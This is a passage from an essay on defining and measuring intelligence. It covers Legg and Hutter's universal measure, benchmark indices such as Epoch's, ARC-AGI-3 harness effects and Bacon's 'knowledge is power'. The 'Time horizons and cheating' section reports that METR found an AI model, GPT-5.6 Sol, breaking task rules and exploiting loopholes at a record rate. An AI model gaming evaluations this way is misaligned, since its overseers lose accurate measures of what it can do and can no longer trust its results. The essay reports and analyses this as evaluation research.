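Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that remembers more of the past scores higher still. Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In their playground example, resting at the foot of a slide brings a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings sixteen times as much as resting, so an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent of Hutter's that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same weighting. It is unclear where people would rank, but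 Legg and Hutter suggest that they might not score far above some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses.

### Why nobody can calculate a score

Establishing K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value but there is no way to tell how close it is.

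Legg and Hutter use an analogy with randomness to defend a definition that nobody can apply exactly. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal and then look for tests that approximate it. A tester could try an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight its result in each by the length of the program that simulates it.

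José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test is a related test that people can take. It replaces K with a version of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. In one question, which has a complexity of 9, the test-taker has to give the letter that comes after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only predicts sequences and never has to act.

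### A toy case

Suppose only two environments exist. E0 rewards action 0 and E1 rewards action 1. Each gives a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so an agent that is always right gets a total reward of 1.

Let E0 have a complexity of 3 bits and E1 a complexity of 5. An agent that always chooses 0 collects a reward of 1 in E0 and nothing in E1, so it scores 2⁻³ = 0.125. An agent that always chooses 1 scores 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. A third agent, which can learn a little, starts with 0 and switches permanently to 1 if the first round gives no reward. It collects 1 in E0 and 1/2 in E1, so it scores 0.125 + 0.015625, or about 0.141.

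But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer on which all the programs run. On another machine, the order of the two complexities could be reversed.

| Agent | E0 has 3 bits, E1 has 5 | E0 has 5 bits, E1 has 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Always 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Starts with 0, can switch | 0.141 | 0.094 |

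The order of "always 0" and "always 1" reverses between the two machines. The learner beats "always 0" on both because it does at least as well in each environment. On the second machine, however, it loses to "always 1", which learns nothing but happens to suit the environment with the greater weight.

Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity (K) usually regard the choice of universal machine as harmless. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines alters K by at most the translator's length. A difference of 1,000 bits is negligible for a program of a billion bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses K as an exponent, so the same difference can multiply an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

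### Leike and Hutter's theorem

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike proved that the choice can move a score almost all the way from one end of the scale to the other. For any agent that a computer program could run, even one that does nothing, a suitable choice of machine brings the score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, the supposedly ideal agent, scores almost zero on some machines.

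The proof for AIXI uses an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and gives full reward forever if it is any other. We can choose a machine on which this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter raise the score of an arbitrary agent by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as that agent's routine is followed, and never gives any reward again after a departure from it. Keeping to the routine is then nearly the best that any agent can do. They call this weighting "dogmatic". An AIXI that starts with it keeps to the routine as long as the rewards are tolerable, and therefore never finds out that departing would not end them. Measured on an ordinary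 machine, it may score close to the minimum. A system that only predicts does not have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted, and odd initial weights cause only a limited number of mistakes.

They also prove that dropping the weights altogether would not help. In the toy case, the learner outranked "always 0" under any weights, as mind A outranked mind C in the earlier example of ability profiles. That changes if we add an environment that gives no reward in the first round and afterwards rewards only agents that still choose 0. The learner switches and gets nothing, while "always 0" gets the reward. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent and any rival that behaves differently, one can construct an environment in which the agent does better than the rival. So when the list contains every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another in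 all of them and better in some. The partial ordering is then empty, and every comparison requires weights.

The usual reply is that some machines are more natural than others. Nobody would seriously choose a programming language whose shortest programs ruin any agent that departs from an arbitrary routine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation never reaches a stable answer. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

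Requiring short translators would also exclude less than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine can need only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, even if its threat works until the agent expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the routine, but this can be very short if the routine is simple, such as "do nothing".

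The theorem means that someone must choose a weighting for reasons that don't come from the formula. Some weightings can still be more reasonable than others, just as exams can be useful even though an examiner could make any student come first by asking only about that student's family. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on any culture or species, but their measure still requires a choice of weights, made at a more abstract level.

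### No free lunch

Equal weights do not solve the difficulty, because every method of searching for a solution does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems of a given kind. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result, called the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1997.

Three boxes may each hold a coin, and a player may open two of them. Anna opens box 1, then box 2 if she found a coin and box 3 if she did not. Ben also starts with box 1, but then opens box 3 if he found a coin and box 2 if he did not. If all eight ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, the second box a player opens holds a coin half the time, whatever the first one held. Both players therefore find one coin on average, and no other plan would do better.

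Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match, which leaves four arrangements. Anna finds 1.25 coins on average and Ben 0.75. Her plan is better because it suits a regularity in where the coins are.

Some critics, such as Bruce Edmonds, concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. Their measure therefore depends heavily on the weighting, since a measure of this kind could not distinguish between agents if it favoured no problems over others.

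The theorem is about an average over every conceivable arrangement, most of which have no pattern. It does not imply that all minds are equal in the actual world, which has regularities. For example, bread that was nourishing yesterday is nourishing today. A mind that can find such patterns does better here than one that cannot, even if it would do worse in some imaginary worlds.

Favouring problems for their simplicity is more doubtful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Wars, elections and markets are more complex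 than that on any ordinary reference machine. Someone who wants to know which agent would do well in those situations has reason to weight environments by how often agents meet them, but this would require facts about the world that Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out.

### Power in the universal measure

Legg and Hutter's definition makes power to act part of intelligence, because V measures how much an agent can get of what it wants. A higher score therefore means more success on average by definition, as in the first half of Patel's dilemma. Every agent starts each environment in the same position, like Stalin and the engineer on their island, so inherited armies and fortunes add nothing to a score.

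A higher score does not guarantee that an agent will win a particular contest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess. The simple agent with its table of past rewards scores higher, although it would lose every game against Deep Blue.

An intelligent choice can end badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The person answering wins each note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person has learnt to say "yes", but the questioner, as planned from the start, shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who has not seen the pattern may say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer because it was the most likely to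 succeed given the evidence.

The formula gives no special weight to power over others, so an agent that lives off its garden scores as well as one that gets the same reward by robbing its neighbours. The choice of reward matters too. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Hutter has predicted that greater intelligence could lead to something like domination. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds that turns more and more matter into computers. Ordinary humans, "being inferior to the virtual intelligences", would compete with them for resources and could probably only flee. But the software minds also think much faster than people and control a growing stock of machines, so the scenario cannot show how much of their victory would be due to intelligence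 rather than speed and resources.

### Chollet's efficiency and Choi's density

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because engineers can build the necessary knowledge into a system or train it on almost unlimited examples. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which is roughly the skill a system reaches on unfamiliar tasks divided by its prior knowledge and experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

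Chollet proposed comparing AI systems with people on human-like tasks rather than across all computable environments. These tasks require only basic notions such as objects and counting, and he designed the ARC benchmark around them. Choosing these tasks is also a way of weighting environments, but Chollet makes the choice explicit.

Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the use of computing resources in the definition. They wrote that a rat with human powers of learning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The two definitions are closer on efficiency in the use of experience, since an agent that needs fewer rounds to learn usually collects more reward.

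Chollet's definition does not include power. The program that needed five million games plays as well as the one that needed 50, so either might win a match between them. A quick learner who has had no chance to learn may have no useful skills. Efficient learners plausibly have an advantage where everyone faces something new and time is short, but that is an empirical claim.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and drops goals and rewards altogether. Choi defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

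log N ÷ C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C is the length of its complete description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting the other.

For example, a table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700. The logarithm of 100 to base 2 is about 6.6, which gives a density of about 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers is a hundred times as long, but the logarithm only doubles, so the density falls. The method taught at school needs the small table and a few rules for carrying, perhaps 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and rises with longer ones. In Choi's terms, using the table is memorising, and using the method is "knowing" multiplication.

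This separates generalising from memorising, but it is not a scale for ranking minds. Choi notes that specialised systems have high densities, while general ones, such as brains and large language models, have low densities because their descriptions are long. A short arithmetic program can therefore have a higher density than a human being. Choi thinks the important question is whether the density keeps growing as the problems get larger. He regards his measure as a complement to Legg and Hutter's, which he thinks measures how well a system can acquire or adapt its methods.

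Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that his measure captures the capacity needed to reach them. The connection is weak, because the density does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. A program that multiplied by a consistent but faulty rule could have the same density as one that multiplied correctly, yet be useless to an engineer.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Choi calculates that a table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation would have about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Whichever definition is right, the machine's replies would persuade or mislead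 someone exactly as well as the same words from a person.

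## Scoring current AI systems on one scale

Since nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure, people compare AI systems using benchmarks. A company that releases a new language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually publishes its scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, programming, science and images. The results often look odd by human standards. In one assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory, which includes recalling what a user said the day before. One research organisation still ranks such systems by a single number, which works better than one would expect given how uneven their abilities are.

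### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The organisation is Epoch AI, and its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about forty benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair, because most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, and a model that took only easy ones would come out ahead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the solution, which is to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. Their formula is

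score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, one far above it scores nearly 100 and one far below it nearly 0. Each model has a single C, which is used for every benchmark.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, model P scores 50 per cent and model Q scores 88 per cent, which puts Q 2 units above P. On the hard one, Q scores 12 per cent and model R scores 50 per cent, which puts R 2 units above Q. R is therefore 4 units above P, although P and R were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that R would score 98 per cent on the easy benchmark and P would score 2 per cent on the hard one, which anyone with access to the models could check.

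Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, adjusting the values until the predictions came as close as possible to the real scores. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are conventions, like the mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 used for IQ scores.

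On this scale, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2, with an uncertainty range of 121 to 130. Another edition of the table lists 125.8, because each new batch of results shifts the estimates slightly. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, lists a score of 167. The rise of about 41 points is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Small gaps are much less informative. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, both from 2026, score 162.5 and 161.7, but each estimate could be wrong by about 3 points, so the index cannot show which is better.

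### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and say they assumed one for simplicity. The assumption fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation on average, though this somewhat overstates its accuracy because they fitted it to the same scores. In a stricter test, they used capability to predict the length of tasks each model could complete, and checked the predictions on models they had held back. The predictions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for predictions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

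Models that rank high on one benchmark also tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks and correlated their rankings of the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The second figure is close to 0.73, the strongest correlation between any two tests in the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery.

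A third analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variance. The leading sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variance. Shalizi's random positive correlations produced a leading factor of about the same size, so this share alone is little evidence of a general capability.

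The next weighted sum separates models that are good at operating a computer or doing office tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI, so the article calls this dimension "Claudiness". This dimension was barely larger than random data would produce, and the remaining ones were no larger than chance would produce. However, the analysis filled in many missing scores by copying from similar models, which may have hidden some real differences.

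Other researchers have found a different number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found only one. It attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human ability, but nobody has yet done the same for AI.

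### One ability or a shared history

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and companies have to work on each one separately. They improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's and Thomson's models produce the same correlations.

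Time alone can create a strong correlation between two abilities. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in vision, and another scores 30 and 20. In 2025, one model scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in vision, and another scores 80 and 70. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at vision, but across all four models the two abilities correlate at 0.92 because both improved between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

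Computing power is another shared cause. In three families of models from Meta, each trained with a single recipe, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training computing power. The average rise was about 0.4 units on their scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1 unit apart. More computing power raises many scores together, but it is not itself an ability. Better food can likewise make children both taller and more attentive at school. A larger model with higher scores might have acquired one general skill or many separate ones.

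Training a model on one skill and then testing it on others would be better evidence than any table of correlations. Skills have transferred in some past systems but not in others. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also suggests testing models on tasks unlike any in their training data, but outsiders do not know what those data contain.

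The common factor is therefore a real pattern among the models that companies have built so far, but the next model may not fit it, especially if its developer trains it for a narrow purpose. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale of intelligence could be the correct one. They start from a performance definition close to Legg and Hutter's, but see no principled way to list and weight the many possible goals and environments. Someone could still choose a list and weights, and even add a rule that a serious weakness lowers the total. A system might score 3.56 under this "Model X", but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a "Model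 Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far above the human level with failures that few people would make. For example, an image classifier can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. They argue that such errors don't prove that the system understands nothing, as critics often claim, since nobody draws that conclusion about people from optical illusions. They are equally sceptical of a language model's high score on an IQ test, because success on IQ puzzles at best goes together with broader abilities in humans, and there is no reason to assume that it does so in a machine.

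Their argument shows that no scale is uniquely correct, and the Epoch index is an example. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though no model had changed.

To be useful, an index only needs to predict something that people want to know. The officials who drew up the decathlon points table had to decide how much a long jump is worth compared with a 1,500-metre run, and other tables would be about as reasonable. A different table might change the winner of a close contest, but any sensible one would rank an Olympic champion above a weekend jogger.

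How much plausible composites disagree is also an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", but among language models these correlations are strong. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. A five-point difference could easily reorder models released in the same season, but it is small compared with the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

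The objection is much stronger when people are on the scale too. In Ho and colleagues' formula, if two benchmarks have the same slope, the one that is easier for any test-taker must be easier for all of them. But GPT-5 did better at mathematics than at remembering yesterday's conversation, and for most people it is the other way round, so no pair of difficulty values can fit both. An AI system can therefore clearly have passed the human level at a particular task, even though "human-level intelligence" on a single scale has no definite meaning.

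### Ten abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to give "human-level" a definite meaning. They count a system as AGI if it matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scored 100 would be an AGI.

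| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores.

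Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 74 if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20 per cent and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally. It would score 44 if the three kinds of memory each counted for 20 per cent instead. Its equal-weight score of 57 therefore does not mean that it was a little over halfway to human intelligence. But no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities, as mind A did against mind C.

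Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an ordinary average because it lets great strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is 16, and its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 0. Fourati's own measure averages the results over a range of means between the ordinary and the harmonic, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24.

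His measure also depends on arbitrary choices. A true geometric mean would be 0, because it multiplies the scores together and one of GPT-5's scores is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times larger would have given a geometric mean of about 25 instead of 16. A comparison with ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle benchmark, gives his measure only weak support. He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on that benchmark, where two versions got about 10 and 18 per cent, but percentages on different tests have no common unit.

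Fourati is right that some weaknesses are worse than an average suggests, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole ability profile along with the total. A model can make up for the amnesia on a short job by keeping the whole conversation in its working memory. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this fails on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated knowledge.

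### One model, two scores on the same day

Even a score on a single benchmark depends on its designers' choices. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the benchmark that Chollet built around his definition, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who tries everything at random scores very low. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

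A language model can play the games only through a harness, which is software that describes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it becomes long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

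OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Without these settings, Sol had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

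The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9 per cent is more relevant to what Astra can achieve in practice, because users can leave on the settings that produced it. Neither score shows much about ability outside the games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

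### Time horizons and cheating

The non-profit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

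When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating, meaning breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but R&D World reports that the uncertainty range then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because many of the longest tasks had dropped out of the data. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

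The choice of how to count cheating affects Sol's rank as well as its score. According to Transformer, a score of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. An employer who wants a working program has good reason to count a faked result as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model could get around restrictions would treat skilful cheating as a sign of ability. If intelligence is defined by performance, the right choice depends on whether the goal is the one METR set or just a high score.

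### Equal steps on the index

Time horizons also show a limit of the Epoch index. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the model's assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ.

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If a model with 130 points can do one-hour tasks, models with 140 and 150 points can do tasks of about four and sixteen hours. The three models are evenly spaced on the index, but the gaps between their time horizons are about 3 and 12 hours. Benchmark scores cannot show which spacing is right. If Ho and colleagues replaced every C and D with e^C and e^D and rewrote the formula to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but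 steady progress on the old scale would become accelerating progress on the new one.

Either scale would show a sudden change of pace. Ho and colleagues found one around April 2024, when the yearly rise in the best models' capability went from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The essay suggests that time horizons may have sped up at about the same time because of a flaw common to both measures, rather than because of faster progress. Developers can train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and scores may then rise faster than the models' other abilities.

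## Bacon's claim that knowledge is power

Even a perfect scale of intelligence would not show whether a higher score brings power. People who believe it does can cite the saying "knowledge is power", usually credited to Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English lawyer and philosopher who became Lord Chancellor. But Bacon was writing about knowledge of causes, and he thought gaining it should depend fairly little on how clever a person was.

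### What Bacon wrote

The closest phrase in Bacon's works is *ipsa scientia potestas est*, "knowledge itself is power", from the *Meditationes Sacrae* (1597). It is a remark in brackets about God. Bacon was attacking people who held that sinful actions come from the human will alone, with no earlier chain of causes, so that God foresees them but does not cause them. He complained that they gave God's knowledge a wider range than his power. He then corrected this, since God's knowledge is itself part of his power, and said that they gave the part of God's power by which he knows a wider range than the part by which he acts.

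Prospect's *A fictitious Bacon* (2005) takes the phrase to mean that knowing and doing are the same for God, because he foresees only what he has already ordained. That may well have been Bacon's view of God, though in this sentence Bacon treats knowing and acting as two parts of one power. On either reading, the phrase has nothing to do with what a well-informed person can achieve.

Bacon applied the idea to people 23 years later, in the third aphorism of *Novum Organum* (1620). He wrote that "Human knowledge and human power meet in one", because "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced".

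Taken literally, Bacon's claim makes knowledge necessary for power but not sufficient. He acknowledged that astronomers can study the heavenly bodies but cannot act on them. He also gave exceptions to the claim that knowledge is necessary, since people discovered gunpowder, silk and the magnet by accident, without first understanding the causes. Brewers likewise made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. In the second book he makes the more defensible claim that knowing causes makes power wider and more reliable. Someone who can produce an effect only in certain materials has imperfect power, whereas knowing the underlying law would let them produce it in materials that look nothing alike.

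### How a cause becomes a rule

The same aphorism contains another famous line, "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed". According to Bacon, people can only put bodies together or move them apart, and nature does the rest. A cook can hang a pot over a fire but cannot order the water to boil. The cook needs a rule about which arrangement will have the desired result, and a statement of the cause supplies one. For example, "salt melts ice" can be restated as the rule "to melt ice, add salt".

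Bacon's main worked example is heat. He listed things that are hot, similar things that are not, and things whose heat varies. He then rejected any proposed cause that was missing from something hot or present in something cold. Each rejection also implied something people could do. He explained that saying thinness is no part of the cause of heat is the same as saying that a dense body can be heated.

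| Proposed cause | Evidence against it | What people can therefore do |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Boiling water is hot but does not glow, and moonlight does not warm | Heat something without making it shine |
| Thinness | Red-hot gold is very dense | Heat a dense body |
| A substance passed on by another hot body | Red-hot iron warms other things without losing weight | Heat something without adding matter to it |
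| Something found only in the heavens | Fires burn on and under the earth | Make heat without the sun |

Motion was the cause that remained. Bacon noted that flames and boiling liquids are always moving, that bellows make a fire hotter, and that pressing down on burning tinder puts it out. He concluded that heat is a motion in which the small parts of a body push outwards while something holds them back. It follows that the way to produce heat is to start such a motion and restrain it, by any available means. Someone without a fire could try rubbing or hammering.

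Bacon was right about the most important point, since physicists now explain heat by the motion of particles. He was wrong about other parts: water just above freezing shrinks as it warms, so the motion need not be expansive, and pressed tinder goes out mainly because it loses its supply of air. He called the result a "First Vintage", meaning a provisional attempt.

The later history of heat only partly supports Bacon's maxim. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a sound theory of heat, so a good deal of power came before the knowledge. But the theory then let engineers calculate the most work that any such engine could get from its fuel, which they could not have learned by tinkering.

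### Method and shared work

Bacon thought his method would let people of almost any ability gain the power that comes from knowing causes. He compared it to a pair of compasses, which lets almost anyone draw a perfect circle, though doing so freehand takes great skill. He claimed that the method "places all wits and understandings nearly on a level". He also thought that cleverness without a method could do harm, just as a fast runner on the wrong road goes further astray.

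In his preface, Bacon imagined men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. A sensible onlooker would think them mad, and madder still if they sent for more men, picked out the strongest or oiled their muscles. Bacon thought that scholars were doing much the same when they relied on their numbers, brilliance or training in logic, instead of on tools that would help the mind as machines help the body.

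They also needed to divide the work. Bacon offered himself as an encouraging example, since he had made some progress alone, in poor health and while busy with affairs of state. He thought people with more leisure could do far better if each took a different task and later generations carried on.

*New Atlantis*, a story published after his death, describes an institution that works in this way. Salomon's House, on the imaginary island of Bensalem, has 36 members. Twelve travel abroad in secret to bring back books and reports of experiments. The other 24 work in groups of three, each with its own task, such as collecting experiments from books, trying new ones, arranging the results in tables or looking for practical uses. Only one group draws general laws from the others' work.

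Bacon exaggerated how far method could replace talent. He admitted in his preface that most people would lack either the time or the "mental power" to follow his method. Nobody has since reduced discovery to rules as simple as those for using compasses, because a researcher has to think of a possible cause before ruling it out. Bacon was more accurate about what happens after a discovery. Archimedes needed an ingenious proof to find the area of a segment of a parabola, but a far less clever student who has learnt calculus can find it in a few minutes.

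### Three ambitions

Near the end of the first book, Bacon ranked three kinds of ambition. The lowest is to extend one's own power within one's country, which he called "vulgar and degenerate". Extending one's country's power over other nations he considered more dignified but just as greedy. The noblest is to extend the power of the whole human race over the universe, which depends entirely on "the arts and sciences". The first two ambitions seek power over other people, while the third seeks a power to act that everyone could in principle share.

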